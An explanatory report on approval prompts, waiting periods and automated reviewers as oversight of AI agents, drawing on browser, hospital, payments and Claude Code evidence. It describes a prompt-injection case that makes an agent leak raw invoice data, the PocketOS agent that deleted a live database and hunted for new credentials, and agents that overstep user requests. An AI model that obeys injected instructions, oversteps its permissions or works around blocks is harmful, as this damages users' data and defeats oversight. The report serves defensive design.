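Studies of web browsers have more hopeful results. Akhawe and Felt recorded how Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users responded to 25,405,944 security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The study avoided the problems of a laboratory because these were ordinary users on their own computers. The table shows how often they continued to the site despite the warning.

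| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of agent products that users click through more than 90 percent of SSL warnings without reading them, which is much higher than either browser's overall rate. Even for untrusted issuers, the type of SSL error Chrome users ignored most, they clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings.

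The differences between the warnings fit the base-rate explanation. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings appear because a site's owner has misconfigured something. People who have seen several false SSL warnings have good reason to doubt the next one, but less reason to doubt a malware warning.

Repetition may explain part of the gap between the browsers. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a faulty site, while Chrome displayed the same warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person would ignore 50 percent of warnings in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome for the same behaviour. They suspected that the repeated warnings also made Chrome users pay less attention, but they did not measure how often people returned to the same sites.

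Browser warnings are also much rarer than approval prompts. Over about five weeks, Chrome installations that displayed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three each, and those that displayed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four. A coding agent can request approval more often than that in a few minutes. The browser warnings also filled the whole page and advised against continuing, whereas an approval prompt is neutrally worded and usually includes a quick way to say yes. The browser results are good evidence that people respond to rare, credible warnings, but they give little reason to expect the same response to the fortieth prompt of an afternoon.

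People also did better in an experiment by Yan that used everyday tasks instead of code. Thirty-four people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping, and had to allow or refuse each of its 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants stopped 59.6 percent of these and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions that the tasks required.

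That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and there are several possible reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language. Seven of the 18 deserved a refusal, so participants soon learned that refusing was sometimes right. They spent only about 142 seconds making decisions over the whole day, or 8 seconds per action, and the day ended long before the fiftieth prompt. Yan did not vary these features separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

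Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Only 4 of the 34 participants refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. By contrast, 27 refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A catch rate based on actions that users might want will understate how much attention they paid.

Yan's results also suggest a limit to how much showing fewer prompts helps. A second group of 44 people saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the harmless actions. They still saw all seven unrequested actions and stopped 53.9 percent of them, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Cutting a session from hundreds of prompts to a few dozen may still help a great deal, but once the list is short, people's decisions probably depend more on the information in each prompt.

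## What should a prompt show to make a reviewer catch mistakes?

A prompt should show what the action will do, what or whom it will affect, and any relevant limit the user has set. Many prompts show only the next step, which can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reviewer has no reason to refuse.

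### Four prompts for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer allowed or refused 12 requests, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the ones that mattered. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction and stated, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether this broke the restriction and could open the log entries behind the statement.

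| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising the facts may also have reduced unsafe approvals, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth prompt than with the third, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organising the facts seemed to save about five seconds per decision, though the plausible range for that saving comes close to zero. Reviewers found both fuller prompts much more demanding than the simplest one, so they might tire of them sooner.

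The first two prompts did not show the user's restriction, and the volunteers were reviewing a task that someone else had supposedly set. A real user would have written the restriction and might remember it, so quoting it could help them less. The third prompt added both the instruction and the log, so we can't tell from the study how much each one helped.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the fourth prompt, the same number as with the third. A single sentence may be too short to explain how private data passed through three or four files.

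The study also assumed that the statement of consequences was correct. In real use, software has to work out the consequences by tracking which files came from which. Hossain and colleagues built such a tracker, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. Without its record of how one file led to another, it detected only 60.0 percent of violations spread over several steps, down from 86.2 percent. A reviewer who trusts a confidently worded summary may overlook whatever the tracker missed, so Hossain and colleagues recommend that the prompt also show where evidence is missing.

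An agent's own description of an action is a worse source than the system that will carry it out, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably misdescribe the action too. In the PocketOS case, a useful prompt would have shown that the request would delete the live customer database and the backups stored with it. Railway hosted the volume that held both, so it was in a better position to supply that description than an agent trying to fix a problem in the test environment.

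### The price of an extra catch

Replacing the simplest prompt with the fullest one adds 16.9 seconds to each decision and reduces unsafe approvals by 30.8 percentage points. If every request were unsafe, each extra catch would therefore take 16.9 / 0.308, or about 55 seconds of reviewing. Harmless requests take extra time too, so if *q* is the share of requests that are unsafe, the price in seconds is

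16.9 / (*q* × 0.308)

The time required rises to about 90 minutes if one request in a hundred is unsafe, and to about 15 hours if one in a thousand is.

Reviewers also refuse more harmless requests when they see the fuller prompt. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, a reviewer who sees the fuller prompt catches one more unsafe request in about every 325 than with the simple prompt, and refuses about 19 more harmless ones. If staff time costs a dollar a minute, as in the earlier examples, the fuller prompt is worth using when an unsafe action would cost more than about $91 plus the cost of those 19 refusals. Leaking a customer database would easily cost that much, but putting a meeting in the wrong calendar would not.

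If a team can make only one change, adding exact details gives the most extra catches for the time it takes. When every request is unsafe, it takes about 61 seconds per extra catch, while adding the instruction and the log after that takes about 140 seconds per extra catch. Adding the details also requires no tracker, since the tool call already contains them.

In practice, catching each additional mistake probably takes more reviewer time than these figures suggest. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to keep looking for problems, and they had only 12 requests to review. With rarer violations and longer sessions, approval fatigue could shrink the difference between the prompts. The times are also medians, which give little weight to the occasional request that takes someone several minutes to work out.

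### Requiring an active response

Hospitals have tested confirmation prompts on much rarer mistakes. Clinicians who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient, for instance after an interruption. Researchers estimate how often this happens by counting orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 such events and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders.

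A randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions tested two prompts, which Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes. One displayed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician had to click once to confirm them. The other kept the order screen closed until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age. Compared with no prompt, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent and the typing reduced them by 40 percent. The plausible ranges, 2 to 28 percent and 29 to 50 percent, do not overlap.

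Typing takes longer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) puts the extra time in Adelman's trial at 6.6 seconds per session. It also describes a similar prompt at a hospital in the Bronx, which took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. Wrong-patient orders in the emergency department fell from about six a week to four, although the test lasted only eight weeks. Staff said the prompt made them notice that they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything, which suggests that requiring people to type helps partly by making them look.

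*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green et al., 2015) tested a confirmation prompt in five emergency departments. Clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity at the start of each session, after a wait of at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Clinicians looked at each prompt for 4.2 seconds on average. Preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or roughly 1,300 prompts.

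Two years later, the error rate was still 24.8 percent lower than before the prompt. This is encouraging because almost every prompt was a false alarm, and people would be expected to stop reading such prompts. But clinicians saw only about 30 prompts per shift, far fewer than many users of coding agents see. At 4.2 seconds each, the prompts added 2.1 minutes per shift. About three-quarters of the errors still happened.

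There are two reasons to expect different results with AI agents. First, a clinician knows which patient they mean and only has to notice that the screen shows someone else, while a person reviewing an agent's action has to work out both what the agent is doing and whether it fits the task. Second, the hospital studies counted only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes. The 1.5 hours therefore prevented one near miss, and many near misses would have done no harm. The studies' method also can't show whether the prompts work equally well against errors that nobody notices, which are more like the irreversible actions that matter most here.

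An active response loses much of its value if people can give it without checking anything. At the Bronx hospital, the prompt covered about three-quarters of the screen, so clinicians could copy the initials and birth year from the patient's record behind it. A prompt that displays a volume's name and asks the user to type it has the same weakness. Asking which volume the user wants to delete before showing the agent's choice would probably be better.

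People also bypass checks that interfere with their work. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff can defeat a barcode check by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband away from the bedside. It also explains why a US safety guide no longer recommends limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Some clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, which created new risks.

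### Making the target easy to recognise

Some of the best hospital results came from changes that don't interrupt anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians placed 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record displayed the patient's photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for factors such as how ill the patients were, the odds of an error were 43 percent lower with a photograph.

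That is about the same reduction as typing achieved in Adelman's trial, but the photographs took clinicians no extra time. The evidence is weaker because the hospital did not assign photographs at random, and the reduction was only 28 percent before adjustment. Still, Weatherford and colleagues cite a second large study with a similar result, and an experiment in which people recognised errors sooner when records included photographs.

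Clearer names can help too. Many hospitals used to register newborns under names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson, which are easy to confuse. One intensive care unit added the mother's first name, so the babies became Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson. According to Columbia University, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, although this was a before-and-after comparison.

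Companies often identify databases, storage volumes and customer accounts by similar names or long strings of letters and digits. A company could instead give its live database and its test copy clearly different names, and display those names in different colours wherever a reviewer sees them. People recognise faces more easily than database names, so the benefit may be smaller than it was with photographs. But once the names are in place, they add no time to each review.

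There is less evidence for varying the prompt's appearance. Böhme and Köpsell's experiment with consent dialogs, described earlier, found that people were more likely to accept a dialog the more it resembled a licence agreement. This is a good reason not to make a deletion prompt look like the fifty routine prompts before it. However, the experiment compared fixed designs, so it can't show whether a prompt that keeps changing would hold people's attention for longer. Changing the appearance at random would also remove a useful signal. If only irreversible actions produce a red prompt, reviewers can tell from the colour that an action is irreversible before they read the text.

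### Asking once instead of every time

A system can also ask people to set rules in advance, so that they face fewer prompts later. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 people in the simulated day of email, travel and shopping described earlier, bringing the total to 113 people. This group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

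These standing rules gave the weakest protection. The rules group stopped 39.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 59.6 percent for people who approved each action and 53.9 percent for people who saw only the actions a model referred to them. After adjustment, the differences were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

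The rules decided few actions in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, these participants approved the seven actions that went beyond the request 66.8 percent of the time. People who were prompted for every action approved the same seven 40.3 percent of the time.

It isn't clear whether setting a rule made people more permissive, or why it would. Anyone who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, so the people who did may already have been more permissive. This difference can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6 percent already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps some participants felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well the system protected them.

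If every participant had set a "never" rule for reading private information, the share of unwanted actions stopped would have risen from 39.6 to 54.3 percent. The rule wouldn't have blocked anything the task required, because both actions that read private information went beyond the request. But participants couldn't have known this when they set their rules, and a real user who bans access to private messages may need an exception the next day.

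The rules saved little time over a short session. With the rules, participants spent 128.8 seconds on average, including the time to set them, compared with 142.1 seconds when approving every action and 120.0 seconds with automated review. They answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so the saving might grow over weeks of use.

Even the rules group stopped almost three times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's coding testers did. The type of task probably contributed, along with the reasons given earlier, such as the short session. A user can easily see that a public post about their travels was not part of the request, while a shell command can be hard to judge even after careful reading.

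Narrower rules may be easier to commit to than a single rule for all deletions or all spending. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a permission system that offers several scopes in each prompt. If an agent tries to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches in only the current file or in its whole folder. Later searches within that scope run without a prompt, and a search outside it triggers a new one.

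Li and colleagues had 16 people use both ConLeash and a conventional prompt with an "always allow" button. Participants granted lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the conventional prompt, where lasting permission covered everything the tool could do. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of tool calls through because an earlier decision covered them. Participants also wrote limits in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to others. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of these 48 limits, and the other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

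These results show that people will use narrower permissions when a prompt offers them. They don't show that people choose the right permissions or refuse harmful actions more often. Someone in a hurry may pick the widest scope to avoid further prompts. In their survey of agent products, Wang and colleagues warn that permissions of this kind tend to grow over time because nothing narrows them.

Asking the user to approve a whole plan takes this approach further. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, but even a carefully reviewed plan doesn't protect the user if the agent departs from it. The invoice agent could have presented a good plan to add up the invoices and send the totals to the auditor, because it read the hidden instructions only after it had started work. The software therefore has to compare each later action with the plan and ask again when an action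 falls outside it. After approving the invoice plan, the user could skip the prompts for opening and adding up invoices, but should still get a prompt before the email goes out, showing that the attachment contains raw invoice rows.

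## When does a waiting period help, and when does it do harm?

A waiting period can prevent a mistake by giving the person who requested an action time to reconsider, new information time to arrive, or someone else time to object. Suppose a manager who is angry about a late delivery tells an agent to cancel the supplier's contract, and the software holds the cancellation until the next morning. By then the manager may have calmed down, the delivery may have arrived, or a colleague may have seen the pending cancellation and pointed out that nobody else sells the part.

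A delay on an agent's action helps only if a person or another system uses the time. An agent has no passing impulse to wait out, so time alone does not improve its decisions. If Railway had held the PocketOS deletion for 48 hours and nobody had looked at it, the database would still have been deleted, on Sunday instead of Friday.

### Time to reconsider

Some US states make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they receive the gun. Anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass, so a buyer who wanted to hurt themselves or someone else may no longer want to by the time the gun is available. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states that changed their waiting periods between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. It estimated that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

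States that adopt a waiting period may differ from the rest in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also looked at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states in 1994. They again estimated a 17 percent reduction in gun homicides, and they estimated a 6 percent reduction in gun suicides. But the law also required background checks, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effects of the two measures.

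Later studies disagree about homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated that waiting periods reduce homicides by only 1 percent from the fifth year onwards, with a plausible range from a 13 percent decrease to a 14 percent increase. UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* describes research in *The Economic Journal* that found no effect on homicides.

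There is more agreement that waiting periods prevent some suicides, but estimates of how many vary. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley that found about 5 percent fewer gun suicides, while a working paper by Hadah estimates a 12 percent reduction. The 2024 study estimated 2 percent, with a margin of error that included zero. In Luca and colleagues' data, the effect on suicides did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

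This evidence applies to people who give agents orders in anger or panic, such as a user who dictates a resignation letter at midnight, but not to an agent that has picked the wrong database. The default also differs, because a gun buyer who has second thoughts can just not come back for the gun, whereas a held action usually goes ahead unless somebody cancels it.

Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state that has no waiting period. Buyers who live closer can presumably drive across the border to avoid the wait. Railway's 48-hour delay had a similar gap because it did not cover the API.

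### Rights that few people use

US law gives consumers three days to cancel many contracts, including most of those they sign with door-to-door sellers. Lawmakers hoped that buyers would reconsider once the salesperson had left. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that must offer this right, most of them home improvement contractors. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, of which 200 answered questions and 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right. Of those 155, 35 percent said that customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did.

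Customers cancelled more often when the seller also told them in person about their right to cancel. Of the businesses that relied on the written notice alone, 53 percent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers who bring it up may differ in other ways, and only about a tenth of the businesses took part, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. Still, the gap is consistent with many customers never reading the notice. Recording an agent's pending deletion in a log that nobody opens is unlikely to work any better.

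The right to cancel may be valuable even if few customers use it, just as people may still be reading prompts even if they approve most of them. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests that sellers may offer better deals because customers can back out. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about the cost of the right said it had cost them little or nothing.

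Like a recovery window, a cooling-off period can end before anyone discovers a problem. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the US Federal Trade Commission. None of those who had made a purchase covered by the cooling-off rule had used it to cancel, but very few had been unhappy within the three days. About 82 percent of buyers had not received the item by then, so they could reconsider the price but couldn't check whether the product worked.

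A waiting period also adds little if people have already had time to think. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, an Australian study, notes that consumers rarely cancel in industries where a long time passes between first contact and signing. A one-day hold on a database move that a team has spent six weeks planning would probably do little, unless the agent had departed from the plan.

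### Time to find something out

The five-day wait of 1994 was meant to give local police time to check the buyer's background, rather than to let tempers cool. In November 1998 a national system of instant checks replaced it, and many states then dropped their waiting periods. This was reasonable if the delay was only there for the check, but it also removed whatever protection the wait gave against impulsive violence. A company that speeds up the automatic checks on its agents' actions should ask whether a hold serves any other purpose before shortening it, because staff may have been using that time to object.

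UK banks can now hold a payment while they investigate it. The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending money from their own accounts. A prompt is a weak defence against this, because the victim wants the payment to go through and may confirm it without hesitation. Since 30 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have been able to delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, sets out the conditions:

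- The firm must have reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It has to establish them by the end of the next business day, and an unusual payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual.
- The firm may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should, without waiting for the fourth day.
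- The firm must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of taking part or the law forbids it.
- The firm must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment.

A hold under these rules can work in all three ways. It gives the customer time to doubt the criminal's story, which the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* calls breaking "the spell". It lets the bank gather information and refuse the payment if it finds good reason. The bank also has the right to hold the payment only while someone is investigating.

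It is too early to say how much fraud the holds prevent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that this kind of fraud fell materially and that the benefits of the UK's policies exceeded their costs in the short term. But it credits in particular the requirement that payment firms reimburse victims, which started in the same month as the holds, so the fall is not good evidence that delaying payments works.

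Payment firms also warned the regulator that a shop that hasn't received a customer's money may assume the payment was cancelled and withhold the goods, only for the money to arrive days later. Agents could make such confusion worse, because an agent that gets no confirmation may conclude that its payment failed and send another. Software that holds a tool call should tell the agent that the action is pending and block duplicates. It should also cover other routes to the same result. Firms pointed out that a customer whose bank refuses a payment may try another bank, and the PocketOS agent looked for a new credential when its own didn't work.

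### When waiting does the harm

A delay does little harm only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which things did get worse during the delay. Taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a particular antibiotic makes bleeding much more likely. Two hospitals in Philadelphia randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two safeguards. In one group, the computer blocked any order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or entered one specific medical reason. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

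The block changed what clinicians ordered much more often. After 57 percent of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 percent of equivalent cases in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

But some patients needed the drug that the alert blocked. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The records showed no injury from the delays, but the hospitals' ethics board considered them serious enough to end the trial early. The board had earlier been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without it.

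The alert had fired for only 52 patients, so four is a large number. The alert might still have been worthwhile, but nobody had established how many bleeds it prevented. The trial also shows that people may not use an emergency route in time, since a phone call to the pharmacy could have released any of the orders. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals afterwards relied on a pharmacist's call, which lets two people discuss the patient before anyone withholds a drug.

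A waiting period can also delay the repair of a mistake that it failed to prevent. Compound is a cryptocurrency lending service that runs as code on a blockchain, and holders of its COMP token decide on changes to that code. They have two days to review a proposal and three days to vote on it, and an approved change then waits in a "timelock" before taking effect. According to the crypto news site Blockworks, the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code, and it made any change take at least seven days.

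On 29 September 2021, Compound's Proposal 62 took effect with a bug that gave some users far too many COMP tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were no controls to switch off the payouts, NewsBTC reported. The problem was public, but the fix had to go through the same seven-day process. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) appeared that evening, and by 3 October users had received more than $110 million worth of tokens by mistake, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two-day wait remains*. Some users returned their tokens, which reduced the loss to about $74 million.

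The repair took effect on 8 October. Compound counted 1,037,107 votes for it and none against. The week of waiting had given opponents time to object, but there were none. The bug in Proposal 62 had gone through a review, a vote and a timelock without anyone stopping it.

The governance newsletter Tally discusses two remedies. One is a partly centralised way to make emergency changes or veto proposals, which Compound's competitor Aave has. The other is to let token holders vote on urgent proposals with a much shorter delay but a higher approval threshold. Both make it easier to push through a bad change, which the delay was meant to prevent. A control that can only pause payouts would carry less risk than one that can rewrite the code, but pausing can also do damage. Tally notes that an early proposal to switch off COMP payments would have affected other services that depended on Compound.

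### A 24-hour hold on a bulk deletion

Suppose an agent at an online shop schedules 40,000 customer accounts for deletion because they appear to have been unused for two years. The shop holds the deletion for 24 hours and notifies the team. There is a 2 percent chance that the list includes active customers by mistake, in which case the deletion would cost the shop $60,000. There is a 50 percent chance that someone opens the notice in time, and a person who opens it has a 40 percent chance of noticing the mistake and cancelling the deletion.

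The hold's catch rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, and it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.2 × $60,000 = $240. The day's delay costs $15 in storage and postponed work. Reading the notice takes ten minutes, or $10 at a dollar a minute, but somebody reads it only half the time, so the average cost is $5. If nobody ever cancels a correct deletion, the hold is worth $220 on average.

The middle column of the table shows this case. In the left column, the notice goes to a shared mailbox that hardly anyone reads. In the right column, it goes to a named person on duty and includes a sample of the accounts with their latest orders.

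| | Shared mailbox | Team notice | Person on duty, with sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone looks | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that they notice | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 0.8% | 20% | 72% |
| Expected loss prevented | $9.60 | $240 | $864 |
| Cost of reading | $0.20 | $5 | $9 |
| Cost of a day's delay | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Net value of the hold | −$5.60 | $220 | $840 |

The delay is the same length in all three cases, but with the shared mailbox the shop would do better to delete the accounts at once. A longer hold would help only if it gave more people a chance to review the deletion. If the team reads its notices every working morning, a second day doubles the wait for little benefit. But a 24-hour hold that starts on a Friday evening may run out before anyone is back at work, which is a good reason to count business days, as the UK payment rules do.

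So far we have assumed that the deletion goes ahead if nobody opens the notice. Suppose the shop instead keeps the deletion on hold until someone does, and that there is a 50 percent chance of this each day. The average wait is two days, which costs $30, and reading the notice costs $10. Because somebody always looks eventually, the catch rate rises to 40 percent and the hold prevents an expected loss of $480. Its net value is $440, twice as much as before, so when nobody needs the action done soon, it is better to wait for someone to look than to treat silence as consent.

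A program could use the waiting period better than the team does. Suppose the mistake put 1,000 active customers on the list, each with a 2 percent chance of logging in on any given day. About 20 of them would log in during the hold, compared with almost nobody from a correct list. The shop could have its software cancel the deletion as soon as five listed customers log in. This would almost always catch this mistake, but it would miss others, such as deleting invoices that the shop has to keep for tax purposes.

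The software should also check the list again just before deleting anything. A customer who had been away for two years might return during the hold and place an order. If the software then ran the original request, it would delete a live order that did not exist when the agent made the list.

All of this depends on a day's delay costing little. With the team notice, the hold isn't worthwhile if the delay costs more than $235. If the shop's disk is nearly full and its website will crash overnight without the extra space, the delay could easily cost more than that.

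### Notices, emergencies and repairs

The notice should go to someone who would recognise a mistake and has the authority to cancel, who may not be the person who gave the agent its task. For the inactive accounts, it might be the head of customer service, who knows that some clients order only every third year. If the agent manages that person's email, the notice needs to arrive some other way, because the agent might archive it. People will also start to ignore frequent notices, much as they do frequent prompts, so a company should delay only actions that are worth someone's time to check.

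A person should be able to shorten the hold in an emergency, but the agent should not, because an agent trying to finish its task has a strong incentive to describe a request as urgent. The company could require two people to agree to an early release, similar to the higher voting threshold that Tally suggests. It should then test how long this takes at night, when one of the two is asleep, because an emergency at that hour that needs an early release will last at least that long.

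Before introducing a waiting period, a company should work out how it would repair a mistake that got through. If every change to a live system has to wait a day, the change that would reverse a bad one has to wait too. Pausing an agent, cancelling its pending actions and withdrawing its credentials should normally take effect immediately, because these steps limit the damage and are usually easy to reverse. Restoring an old copy of the data can erase later work, so a quick call to a second approver makes more sense than a 24-hour wait or no check at all.

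## Can an AI reviewer replace the person who approves?

For routine coding, an AI reviewer can probably replace a person who clicks through approval prompts, but it is a worse substitute for a careful person who knows the system. The best evidence comes from auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a fixed order of steps:

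1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip review.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to certain settings files still need review.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.
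4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do its task.

The third step can involve two checks. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so few have to wait for the second.

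The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the tools return, since a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans that material before the agent reads it. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the reviewer became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only the tool calls, the reviewer caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

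Because the reviewer doesn't see tool results, it can't always verify the agent's facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from other sources. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

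Auto mode would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion if the agent had been running in Claude Code. The search for a token might have escaped review, because Claude Code lets agents search files freely. But the request to Railway would have gone to the reviewer, and Anthropic's current block list includes deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

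Auto mode would have been less dependable in Summer Yue's case. Its reviewer enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost when the transcript is compressed, as Yue thought hers had been. A blocking rule in the settings would remain in force after compression.

### What happens after a refusal

A refusal doesn't normally end the task. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. In this and two similar cases, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user.

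If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Three refusals in a row are unlikely to be chance. If the reviewer blocked harmless actions at random at its overall March 2026 rate of 0.4 percent, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million attempts. Either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous, or the reviewer keeps making the same mistake. According to Anthropic, the usual cause is that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. Users may therefore learn that even these rare prompts are mostly false alarms, and approve a dangerous action as a result.

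An agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask. Under Anthropic's March design, such a run ended when it reached the limit. In the version Anthropic now documents, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false blocks from ruining an overnight job, but it also lets an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions continue until somebody checks on it.

### False blocks against missed dangers

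In March 2026, Anthropic reported how often the reviewer made each kind of mistake. It tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
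| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

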